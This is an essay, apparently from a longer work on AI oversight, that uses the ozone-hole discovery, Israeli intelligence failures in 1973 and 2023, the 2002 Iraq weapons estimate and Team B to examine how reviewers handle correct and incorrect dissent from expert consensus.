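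An organization without an answer key would see little of this. If it graded its final answers against the expert consensus, 1,081 of 1,100 would match, so its system would appear to be 98% accurate when the true figure is 93%. The review log would show that reviewers rejected 81 of the 100 divergent outputs, though only 60 were wrong. Anyone who trusted those verdicts would conclude that the AI is wrong four times in five when it contradicts the experts, and future reviewers might then become even more skeptical. A random check of the outputs that agree with the experts could reveal some of the 50 errors that the AI and the experts share.

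### Delay and the ozone hole

A correct warning can also pass review too late. If a quarter of the 16 upheld warnings in the example were useless by the time the review ended, only 12 of the original 40 would do any good.

People often cite the Antarctic ozone hole as a case in which a computer suppressed a warning. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. By the early 1980s scientists knew that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigeration, could destroy it, but they expected the damage to be slow. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that the predicted loss was about 1% per decade in the total amount of ozone overhead, with the first signs expected about 40 km up. Nobody predicted that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica would vanish each spring.

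In the popular story, NASA's satellite recorded the ozone loss, but its software threw the data away. A teaching page, the Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, still describes scientists programming a computer to ignore readings outside the expected range. When the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story, he received a letter from Richard McPeters, then head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team, which he published in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters blames the myth on a colleague who gave a wrong answer in a television interview, and explains that the software flagged doubtful readings but kept them.

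One of its flags marked any reading below 180 Dobson units. (A hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick at standard temperature and pressure.) McPeters calls this a reasonable check, since nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983, and some of the satellite's 50 million measurements a year were bound to be faulty. The threshold also reflected the limits of the method, because the software interpreted the satellite's signals using 21 standard ozone profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and could not reliably process readings far outside that range.

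The satellite recorded the deep ozone loss of October 1983, but NASA was about nine months behind in processing its data. Bhartia and McPeters date the processing of the October data to June 1984. McPeters gave July in an earlier letter, and the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt gives August in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). When NASA processed the data, the number of flags jumped, and the team noticed within hours.

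They first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled out a malfunction. They then compared its readings with those from a South Pole ground station they had long trusted. The satellite showed fewer than 180 units where the station had recorded about 300, which looked normal, so the satellite's readings looked wrong.

The station was wrong because its observers had used the wrong wavelengths, and its scientists withdrew the readings in 1986. The British station at Halley Bay had correct measurements but did not send them to the international archive that NASA used. The NASA team had good reason to test an aging satellite against a trusted instrument, but the checking was one-sided. Nobody seems to have tested the trusted instrument with equal care, because its readings were what everyone expected.

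Bhartia and McPeters write that new South Pole data for October 1984 finally confirmed the satellite's readings. In December the team submitted a summary to a conference in Prague the following August. The British Antarctic Survey published first, in *Nature*, in May 1985. Its paper reported a steep decline at Halley Bay and suggested that chlorine was responsible. In Prague, NASA showed a map on which the loss covered the whole continent.

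The flag accounts for only part of the delay.

| Stage | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 to mid-1984 | 8 to 10 months | Slow computers and data transport |
| Mid-1984 to December 1984 | 4 to 6 months | Checking the readings, and waiting for new data |
| December 1984 to August 1985 | 8 months | Waiting for the conference |

The flag delayed the finding by at most the four to six months in the middle. Scientists who saw a hole in the ozone layer on an unflagged map would also have wanted to confirm it from the ground, and would have met the same false readings. Bhartia told Hansen (2012), in an interview in *Discovering the ozone hole*, that the team wanted to take its time and be sure the hole was real. A faster review also wouldn't have helped NASA publish first if the team had still waited for the August conference.

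These accounts come mostly from the NASA scientists, who had a reputation to defend. Joe Farman, who led the British work, gave a different account in an oral history interview, which a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article. He says that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking, but he also accepts that NASA kept the data and knew about the low readings before the British paper appeared. Schmidt's article links to the summary that NASA submitted, which supports the team's claim that it noticed the low readings without the British paper.

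The delay probably did little damage. Schmidt thinks several groups were so close to the discovery that the negotiations leading to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, would have gone much the same way anyway. Bhartia told Hansen that the discovery led to the treaty, but later wrote with McPeters that it arguably had no direct influence on the signing. A six-month delay could have mattered far more with a faster-moving danger.

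Defenders of disagreement triggers can fairly reply that the flag helped. The sudden rise in flags made NASA's scientists look at Antarctica, and without it the low values might have sat unnoticed among millions of others. This is a strong argument for flagging, but not an answer to the objection about how people check what they flag. The ozone warning was also harder to dismiss than many others would be. The flagged readings came in large numbers from one part of the world while readings elsewhere stayed normal, so a broken instrument was an unlikely explanation. A reviewer who saw just one of them would probably have taken it for a transmission error.

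## Dissent that was ignored before intelligence failures

NASA's scientists noticed the low ozone readings quickly and had the authority to investigate them. An intelligence analyst who disagrees with colleagues usually can't act until a superior accepts the warning. Later inquiries have shown in some detail how far a correct dissent got in three cases: Israel's failures to foresee the attacks of 1973 and 2023, and the 2002 conclusion by US intelligence agencies that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear weapons program that no longer existed.

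### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on October 6, 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. They wanted to recover land that Israel had captured in 1967. Until that morning, Israeli military intelligence had called war improbable.

Israelis later called the belief behind this judgment "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, it held that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at the main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only alongside Egypt. The belief rested on good information about what Egypt's leaders thought they needed, and for several years events seemed to confirm it. But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to use the weapons Egypt already had to seize a limited area beyond the Suez Canal, with ground-based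 missiles for protection against Israeli aircraft, and then press for negotiations. Israel's analysts missed this change and kept waiting for Egypt to acquire better aircraft.

Geller reports in *Israel Military Intelligence* that by mid-1973 Israeli intelligence analysts expected any attack to begin with Egyptian troops crossing the Suez Canal and advancing about ten kilometers. The analysts also knew that Egypt had the troops, bridging equipment and missiles to attempt this, but they doubted that it intended to.

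Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov disagreed. He was a junior intelligence officer in Southern Command, which faced Egypt, and he tracked Egyptian units and their positions. On October 1 he wrote that the huge deployments and exercises along the canal looked like camouflage for a real crossing. When nothing happened, he wrote a more comprehensive assessment on October 3. Both went to Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, the command's chief intelligence officer, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Gedalia fully accepted the conception and ignored them, and Siman-Tov's argument never reached the leaders of military intelligence.

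Later research has found that others in military intelligence resisted the conception besides Siman-Tov, whom Geller describes as the only researcher to do so. The intelligence chiefs of the navy and of Northern Command, which faced Syria, also thought that war was coming. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that superiors reprimanded an intelligence officer for predicting a Syrian attack. By October 5, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria at headquarters considered war certain or highly likely. The politicians and generals who read the agency's report that day did not know this. They saw a long list of warning signs followed by the usual reassuring conclusion, which they received as the experts' consensus although by then it was the view of a few people at the top.

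Israeli intelligence officers explained the Egyptian buildup before the Yom Kippur War as an exercise. Major General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, told the commission investigating the war that Egypt had massed troops along the canal three times since 1971 without attacking. He argued that an officer who saw this for the fourth time would naturally read it "as data of a drill", according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. The commission replied that the size and direction of this deployment had no precedent.

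The explanation also had a logical problem. A large exercise and preparations for an attack can look much the same until troops start to cross. If a troop movement is equally likely in both cases, seeing it does not change the odds of war, however many such movements an analyst sees. To tell the two apart, Israel needed evidence that an exercise would not produce.

The commission criticized Zeira for "exaggerated caution" in not using additional measures that could have revealed more. One of these was probably a set of secret listening devices inside Egypt, which Zeira described as insurance in case the analysts were wrong. The devices ran for only a few hours, several days before the war, and Israel's leaders took the absence of alarming intercepts as another sign that Egypt would not attack. Several historians and former officers say that Zeira refused to switch them on earlier because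 he thought an attack unlikely and didn't want to risk losing them. Zeira denied this, but if it is true, his confidence in the conception kept him from gathering evidence that might have refuted it.

The consensus finally broke early on October 6, when the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, telephoned from Europe with a trusted spy's warning that war would come that day. Geller writes that the spy's message gave the time as the afternoon or before sunset, but that this had become 6 p.m. by the time it reached Israel's leaders. The attack came at about 2 p.m. Even at a cabinet-level meeting shortly after 8 a.m., Zeira doubted that Sadat would attack, according to the Center for Israel Education's summary *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), which includes translated minutes. The chief of staff, David Elazar, told the same meeting that reservists made up three-quarters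 of the army and that calling them all up would take 24 hours. Egypt's planners had expected Israel to have three to fifteen days' warning.

On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones. Israel recovered and won militarily, but CIE puts its losses at 2,569 soldiers.

The Agranat Commission blamed the failure on stubborn adherence to the conception, the misreading of numerous warnings that contradicted it, and Zeira's promise that he would always be able to give enough notice to mobilize the reserves. The commission considered that promise baseless. It recommended removing Zeira, his deputy Aryeh Shalev, Elazar, and Gedalia, who had received Siman-Tov's reports. Shalev had testified that he was always willing to reconsider the conception, but the commission found no departure from it in his department's documents or his own statements. It also objected that a single body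 evaluated intelligence for the whole government, which left ministers without a second opinion.

The commission thought Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilization at the start of the week and an extensive one by October 5, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. Reviewers could likewise respond to a disputed warning by taking precautions before deciding who is right.

Elazar later said he would have mobilized sooner if he had received more of the information, though he had a reputation to defend. Siman-Tov's reports would have been less likely to persuade Zeira, who had already dismissed similar concerns from the head of the Mossad.

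### Iraq, 2002

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on a war with Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. An Estimate gives the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, which finished this one in less than three weeks. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Most agencies believed that Iraq had begun to rebuild its nuclear program around the end of 1998, when UN inspectors left.

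In this case, the consensus was that Iraq was a threat, and the dissenters doubted it. The alarm was understandable, because analysts had underestimated Iraq before and did not want to do so again. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear program had been much further along than US intelligence believed, and Iraq then obstructed inspections for years.

The most important new evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of tubes of a strong aluminum alloy. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a very fast rotor, and such a tube could in principle serve as the rotor. CIA analysts argued that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors. They considered the material too expensive, and the required dimensions too exact, for ordinary rockets.

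The Department of Energy, which employs the US government's centrifuge specialists, disagreed. Its experts thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, partly because their walls were too thick. They also found that the tubes had the same dimensions as ones Iraq had already used to make 81-millimeter artillery rockets.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) went further. It accepted that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire relevant equipment. INR wrote that Iraq might have restarted a coherent weapons program, but it did not think the known activities made a compelling case for this and called the evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment". It therefore refused to predict when Iraq would have a bomb. It deferred to the Energy Department's specialists on the tubes, and added that Iraq wanted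 a very large number of them, had tested them in ways that suggested another use, and had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret.

The Energy Department rejected the main piece of physical evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but it accepted that conclusion on other grounds. The Robb–Silberman commission, which President Bush appointed to investigate the failure and which reported in 2005, heard that the department had been reluctant to deny on the eve of a war that Iraq was rebuilding the program. If so, pressure from the consensus had weakened the department's dissent before anyone voted on it.

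Agency representatives reviewed the draft together, and the heads of the agencies then approved it. The finished Estimate included both dissents, but neither changed its conclusions. INR explained its view in several paragraphs, and a note in the main judgments recorded that the Energy Department did not think the tubes were for centrifuges.

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialized in foreign ground weapons, had supported the majority's view, advising that the tubes were unlikely to be meant for rockets. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report and the Robb–Silberman report both found this advice badly mistaken, because rocket makers, including American ones, commonly used the same alloy. The advice was part of the reason the agencies outvoted the government's centrifuge experts.

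Public accounts of the judgment described the dissents more vaguely. An unclassified version of the Estimate, published on October 4, said that most specialists thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, while "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. It did not reveal that the doubters included the department with the most expertise, or give INR's reasons. Congress authorized the war a week later. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, but that most American experts thought they were for centrifuges.

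In March 2003, before the invasion, UN nuclear inspectors who had returned to Iraq reported no evidence that Iraq had intended the tubes for anything except rockets. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The Senate committee concluded that the intelligence had not supported the majority's judgment and that INR had been right to find the case unconvincing.

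Robb and Silberman's commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It partly blamed analysts for reversing the burden of proof: they assumed Iraq had weapons programs and in effect required evidence that it did not. Dissenters normally have to overcome an assumption of safety when they warn of a danger, and INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, bore the same burden when it doubted a danger that others assumed.

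The judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons was also wrong, but no agency dissented from it. A reviewer who examined only the points in dispute would have scrutinized the aluminum tubes and accepted this judgment.

The case also shows that dissent can be reassuring. An AI system could likewise contradict experts by reporting that a danger they fear isn't there. Overseers may be less inclined to check such an output, since nobody has to respond to it. The Sentinel researchers, for example, left such outputs out of their arbitration. INR's experience suggests that a reassuring dissent can deserve as much attention as a warning, because acting on a false alarm can kill a great many people.

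### Israel, October 2023

On October 7, 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, broke through the border into Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Israeli military intelligence had obtained a plan for such an attack more than a year earlier.

*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes a consensus among Israeli officials that Hamas couldn't launch a large ground attack and didn't want to, because it benefited from calm. Gazans were earning wages in Israel, and money was arriving from the Gulf. If Hamas did invade, officials expected a few dozen fighters. Recent events seemed to support this view. According to The Jerusalem Post, Hamas had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another Gaza group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022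 and May 2023.

The captured plan, which the Israeli army code-named "Jericho Wall", ran to about 40 pages. Hamas would use drones to disable cameras and communications, then attack military bases and kibbutzim (small rural communities) on a sabbath or a Jewish holiday, and October 7 was both. The army obtained this version in the spring of 2022. Ben-Zur (2026) writes in *Questions Remain About Leadership Failures in the Aftermath of Oct. 7* that the defense establishment knew of a plan to raid Israeli communities and bases as early as 2016, and received updates in 2018 and 2022. The Jerusalem Post reports that intelligence officers who read the 2022 version failed to connect it with the earlier ones. They might have taken it more seriously if they had made the connection.

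In May 2022 the commanders of military intelligence and Southern Command received a briefing on Hamas's invasion plan. In July the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, told senior commanders that such an invasion was the gravest threat their forces faced. But the senior officials thought Hamas was incapable of it, dismissed the plan as aspirational, and took no action. Hanauer and Connell add that nobody ordered analysts to look for signs that Hamas was putting the plan into practice.

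A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, found such signs anyway. In July 2023 the sergeant, called V in public accounts, reported that several battalions of Hamas's elite force were training twice a week, apparently to seize kibbutzim across the border. She wrote that this was "a plan designed to start a war", and several colleagues agreed. A senior intelligence officer replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary" and they needed to separate what Hamas was doing for show from what was realistic.

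V wrote again shortly before the attack, in an email to the Gaza Division's intelligence director and other senior officers. She argued that, after the training, Hamas had forces that had practiced the attack and could carry it out when ordered, so the captured document was "no longer a plan only on paper". Senior officers had rejected the plan in 2022 because they thought Hamas lacked the ability to carry it out, and V was presenting evidence that it had since acquired some of that ability.

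*Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) describes a Unit 8200 report, written weeks before the October 7 attack, on a Hamas exercise that included capturing 200 to 250 hostages. Junior intelligence staff say they alerted senior officers, who ignored them, but army sources say the unit never sent the report to the highest ranks. The army sources also say that a junior officer in the Gaza Division recognized the report's importance on October 1 but discussed it only with more junior people.

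Women soldiers who watched the border cameras also reported increasingly frequent rehearsals and surveillance near the fence. A superior told them that the people there were just farmers, and a senior commander threatened to court-martial a sentry if she kept talking about "nonsense".

The army published the results of its own inquiries in February 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, V's warnings largely got no further than a lieutenant colonel in the Gaza Division's intelligence staff, whom it calls A. He considered a major invasion a fantasy and did not pass her warnings to the top of military intelligence. After she filed another warning in September 2023, he either kept it to himself or waited until October 3 to pass it on, in vague terms.

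The inquiry also makes A's decision easier to understand. V had been warning of an invasion since 2022 but had never predicted when it would come, and the army considered its own April 2023 alert a false alarm. After the September exchange, she and A agreed to keep discussing the question. Neither seems to have thought the invasion was only days away.

Some reasons for doubting V were unrelated to her evidence. She was a non-commissioned officer who had done the research on her own initiative. Her unit mainly collected intelligence, while the army's recognized experts on interpreting it worked in the Analysis Division. The Jerusalem Post suggests that her distance from the division may have helped her, since she felt less need to follow the accepted view. Wagner (2024), in *Israel’s Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*, reports that the border sentries blamed sexism as well as rank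 for the dismissal of their warnings. Wagner also cautions that most of the early evidence came from leaks, which may have been selected to keep attention on the army and away from politicians.

The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had its own warning from an informant in Gaza. Managers judged the report unimportant because they assumed that other intelligence would confirm an attack if one were near. Zeira had made a similar assumption 50 years earlier, when he set aside the evidence he had because he trusted that better evidence would arrive in time.

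Israeli officers received at least five warning signs the night before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports the army's finding that officers explained away each one, mainly because similar things had happened before without an attack. One sign was that Hamas members were activating Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. The Shin Bet counted 45 of these cards but discounted them because Hamas had activated a similar number a year earlier, according to Indiana Public Media's *What went wrong?*, an NPR report on the agency's own inquiry.

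Several weak signs can matter together even if each has a plausible innocent explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 1,000, and that each of five signs is twice as likely before an attack as on a quiet night. One sign alone raises the chance only to about 0.2%. If the signs are independent, all five together multiply the odds by 32 and raise the chance to about 3%. An attack is still unlikely, but a 3% chance could easily justify waking the garrison. A single exercise could have caused several of the real signs, in which case they were not independent and the combined evidence was weaker.

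At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet told other security bodies that the activity "could point to Hamas offensive activity", and it later sent a small team south. Army commanders did not raise the alert level of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division, 157 of whom died that day. One reason was fear that visible preparations would show Hamas how Israel was watching it. The army's inquiry concluded that commanders could have improved readiness without exposing sources. It also found that different officials had seen different parts of the evidence, and that one person who had seen all of it would probably have issued an alert.

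The Shin Bet published a summary of its inquiry in March 2025, admitting that it had obtained versions of the attack plan in 2018 and 2022 but never treated them as a realistic threat. Ben-Zur, who once headed the agency's research division, argues that the problem was partly organizational, because the Shin Bet, a counterterrorism service, had the main responsibility for warnings about Gaza even after Hamas had built something closer to an army. The inquiry recommended giving the military responsibility for warnings of war. In February 2026, Ben-Zur was still calling for a state commission that could also examine the prime minister's role, a question that neither the Shin Bet nor the military could settle by investigating itself.

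### Where each dissent stopped

| Dissent | Who judged it | Main reason for rejection | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siman-Tov, 1973 | His immediate superior | The buildup was an exercise | Never passed up |
| INR and the Energy Department, 2002 | The other intelligence agencies | The tubes were unsuitable for rockets | Recorded and outvoted |
| Gaza Division briefing, 2022 | Senior commanders | Hamas was incapable of the attack | Reviewed and rejected |
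| V, 2023 | Intelligence officers above her | The scenario was imaginary | Reviewed and rejected, then passed up late and vaguely, if at all |

Treating an AI's disagreement with expert consensus as a warning sign most resembles what happened to V. Her reviewer understood her claim but judged it against the belief she was challenging.

An automatic trigger would have sent Siman-Tov's report past Gedalia, which might have helped, but the result would have depended on who received it. Zeira would probably have rejected the report, but the senior analysts at headquarters might not have, since by October 5 nearly all of them expected war. Similarly, the Gaza Division's briefing reached senior commanders but did not help, because they already shared the consensus.

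The Iraq Estimate more closely resembles a panel that settles a disagreement by majority vote. Its main advantage is that it preserved the dissenters' reasons, so Powell knew the evidence was in dispute and investigators could later see exactly who had been right and why. But a majority vote gives no extra weight to the people who know most about a particular question, and a printed dissent has little effect if the summary most people read refers to the dissenters only as "some".

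None of these organizations would have mobilized troops or canceled a war on the word of one analyst or a minority of agencies. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the share of correct warnings that people would have acted on without a review was close to zero. The reviews failed to get correct warnings acted on, but they did not block responses that would otherwise have happened. A review could block such responses when an AI system's alarms normally lead straight to action.

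An AI model has no exact equivalent of V's low rank, but a reviewer might distrust its output because it came from a machine, or because the developers built the system for some other purpose, much as officers discounted V because her unit collected intelligence. An organization can test a model on thousands of past cases to find out how far to trust it, which nobody could do with a sergeant. But Siman-Tov and V could decide for themselves to write again, with more evidence, after their superiors dismissed their warnings. An AI system can do this only if the people who run it let it reopen a rejected warning.

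## What the intelligence cases can and cannot show

Siman-Tov, INR and V are famous because they were right. After a disaster, commissions and historians look for people who predicted it, and they usually find some. They rarely study an analyst who predicted a war that didn't happen. So the cases can't show how often reviewers are wrong to reject a dissent.

The table compares two invented agencies over the same period.

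| | Correct dissents accepted | Correct dissents rejected | Wrong dissents accepted | Wrong dissents rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 36 | 4 | 10 | 150 |
| Agency B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

In a hypothetical comparison, Agency A accepts 90% of the correct dissents it receives, and 97% of the dissents it rejects are wrong, while Agency B rejects every correct dissent. Both have had four disasters in which superiors ignored someone who was right, so a historian who studied only those disasters could not tell the agencies apart.

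Successes are also harder to see than failures. If a commander believes a warning and strengthens the border, the enemy may decide not to attack, and then nobody can be sure that an attack was coming.

The cases can show how a review fails. One well-documented example is enough to show that a reviewer can understand a correct, detailed warning and still not pass it on. To learn how often this happens, a researcher would have to follow every dissent to its outcome, as breast screening researchers can do with the alarms that human readers dismiss.

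### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained why warnings look so much clearer afterward. American officials could read Japan's coded diplomatic messages and knew that war was close. Wohlstetter argued that they had plenty of *signals* (evidence that pointed to an attack on Hawaii) but much more *noise* (irrelevant or contradictory evidence). Much of what they knew pointed to Southeast Asia, which Japan also attacked. The army in Hawaii had spent weeks on alert in 1940 against a raid that never came. Nobody could confidently separate the signals from the noise until after the attack.

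The evidence was also mixed on the night before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Ynetnews reports that officers received numerous reassuring signs besides the five warning signs. The border was so quiet that a duty intelligence officer had nothing to write in the daily report. Officers could also explain the activity they did see as Hamas preparing to defend itself, because leaks from a recent cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders.

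Reassuring signs can offset alarming ones. In the earlier calculation, five signs raised the chance of an attack from 0.1% to about 3%. Three reassuring signs, each half as likely before an attack as on a quiet night, would lower it to about 0.4%. But reassuring signs count only if the enemy can't easily fake them. Israeli intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that Hamas had run a long and sophisticated disinformation campaign. An attacker who can keep the border quiet before an attack will do so, and a quiet border is then no evidence that an attack is unlikely.

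Whether evidence looks like a signal also depends on what the observer already thinks possible. Ilnai (2024), in *The signs were there*, quotes a former intelligence officer who compares the situation to spotting two Russian submarines off Tel Aviv. Nobody would evacuate the city unless they already knew of a Russian plan to attack it. The three generals who discussed the signs by telephone at about 4 a.m. on October 7 reportedly did not know about the captured Hamas plan or V's warnings. Passing a disputed warning upward can therefore help even if its recipients don't believe it, because they may recognize later evidence that fits it.

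### Earlier warnings of a Hamas attack

Israeli officers had responded to warnings before October 2023, and no attack had followed. The army wrote off the April 2023 alert as a false alarm. The news service JNS relays a television report that another warning, about six weeks before the October attack, put the whole sector on high alert. Ilnai adds that no infiltration had followed any of the earlier SIM card activations, including one at Passover 2022. One senior officer described those nights as "Hamas drilled, the IDF drilled."

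A reviewer should lose some, but not all, confidence in a warning when nothing happens. Suppose a reviewer initially gives V a 50% chance of being right that Hamas intends to invade, and thinks that if V is right, the chance of an invasion in any given month is 5%. The probability of fifteen quiet months would then be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, if V is right, and 100% if she is wrong. The reviewer's confidence in V should therefore fall from 50% to about 32%. That would justify some impatience, but not treating an invasion as a fantasy.

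The April alarm may not have been false. The army later learned from captured documents and interrogations that Hamas had come close to a mass invasion in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. DT Next's *Hamas onslaught was originally planned for April 5* relays a report by Israel's Channel 12 that Hamas canceled the April 2023 attack because Israel had raised its alert level. The report cites unnamed soldiers from Unit 8200, who had an interest in crediting their own unit. The Jerusalem Post confirms that Hamas nearly attacked, but doesn't explain why the group held back.

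If the soldiers are right, the warning prevented what it predicted, and that made the next warning less believable. Dissents are also harder to score, because some warnings that look wrong may have worked in the same way. An organization could record such cases as unresolved instead of counting them against whoever gave the warning.

### When the dissenters were wrong

In 1974 Wohlstetter's husband, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter, accused American intelligence of repeatedly underestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. Two years later the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts examine the government's secret evidence and write competing estimates. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, was called Team B. The organizers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the official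 analysts did.

Team B argued that the analysts counted weapons but neglected intentions, and that they wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win such a war.

Some of Team B's claims were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn (1993), in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment*, puts the real number at 235. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way to detect submarines without sound, but suggested that it might have deployed one anyway. No evidence could refute a dissenter who reasons like this, because they can treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the enemy has hidden the system well.

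Pipes continued to defend Team B's account of Soviet intentions. The official analysts had underestimated Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s, so it was reasonable to ask for a second opinion. But anyone who had concluded from the Yom Kippur War that dissenters are usually right would have been too quick to believe Team B three years later.

A better test is to score every forecast, including the ones nobody remembers. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes did this for 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not, and their main fault was underconfidence. This supports giving weight to the official view. But a good average can hide a rare and disastrous failure, and the study did not compare dissenters with the colleagues they contradicted.

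In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang came closer to that comparison, though with economists. They found that forecasters in a regular *Wall Street Journal* survey who had correctly predicted more of the extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall. Someone who often makes extreme predictions will eventually get a few right, so one such success is a poor reason to trust a dissenter or an AI model. V's evidence about Hamas's training was a better reason to take her seriously than any earlier success would have been.

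### Can anyone prevent these failures?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable, partly because the usual remedies are impractical or create new problems. Analysts who always assume the worst will miss fewer attacks, but constant alerts are expensive, can provoke the enemy, and lead people to ignore alarms. Leaders who receive several competing opinions may have no time to weigh them, or may choose the one they like. A devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, will be wrong most of the time, so colleagues come to treat the objections as a ritual.

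Israel's reforms after 1973 show how a remedy can cause problems. The government gave the Mossad and the Shin Bet a larger role so that it would not rely on military intelligence alone for important questions. The Jerusalem Post argues that the change went too far in 2012, when the Shin Bet became the only agency running spies in Gaza. Uri Sagi, a former head of military intelligence, told Ilnai that nobody was clearly in charge there anymore. Like Ben-Zur, he noted that the Shin Bet was focused on terrorism, not war. On the night of the attack, the Shin Bet's leading assumption was a limited incursion.

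Wirtz (2024) argues in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* that Betts's work contains a paradox. Betts holds that intelligence failures are inevitable, but also that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure. The second claim encourages people to keep looking for a way to prevent failures.

Hanauer and Connell argue that Israel would probably have prevented the 2023 conflict, or greatly limited it, if officials had properly analyzed, shared and acted on the intelligence they already had. JNS reports that one warning email sent on October 6 apparently went unopened. Senior officers quoted in the same report believe Hamas would not have attacked the next day if the sector had been on high alert.

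Responding to the warning might only have postponed the attack. If Hamas had waited, commanders would have recorded another false alarm and become even more reluctant to respond. To break this cycle, they would have needed to change their minds about what Hamas wanted, or keep enough troops at the border that they no longer depended on a timely warning.

Erik Dahl avoids some of the selection problem in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) by comparing failures with successes, such as the American victory at Midway six months after Pearl Harbor. He argues that broad warnings are common but rarely lead to action, and that leaders are more likely to act on precise information about a particular attack, if they are willing to listen. This gives overseers of AI systems a reason to ask a model what it expects to happen, where and when. But precise information may arrive late or not at all,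 so overseers who required it before taking any precaution would ignore many correct warnings.

Stein (2024), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, doubts that organizational reforms can solve the whole problem. In the summer of 2023, the leaders of two Israeli intelligence agencies warned that Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas saw the country's political divisions as weakness and would go to war. Stein argues that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu discounted these warnings because they conflicted with his political priorities, and signaled that he would want detailed information to support any future warning of war. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, also argue that contrary assessments lacked the weight to change assumptions rooted in the prime minister's policies. But they note that no evidence had emerged that political leaders knew of the captured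 plan. If those leaders didn't know of it, they could have influenced how officers treated it only indirectly.

The agency leaders' warnings complicate the claim that the problem is suppressed dissent. The prime minister set these warnings aside even though they came from the people who ran the organizations that employed the experts, not from junior analysts contradicting the experts. Some of what looks like hostility to dissent may be a general reluctance to act on warnings that are vague, politically unwelcome or costly to heed. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to compare dissenting warnings with equally specific warnings that the experts endorsed.

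### Israel's devil's advocate unit

After the Agranat Commission's inquiry into the 1973 war, the Israeli army created a unit to challenge its own intelligence assessments. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for, roughly, "the opposite is more likely". The army also had a "different opinion" procedure, which was supposed to get dissenting assessments to senior levels whatever the author's rank.

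In 2023 the unit challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet, as it was meant to. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes a letter that the unit's head wrote in December, two months after the attack. He recalled disputing the belief in two papers, dated September 21 and 26, which he said went to all the decision-makers in the military and the political leadership. He also made the argument in a speech at an annual strategic assessment on September 26 and in a debate before the head of military intelligence the next day.

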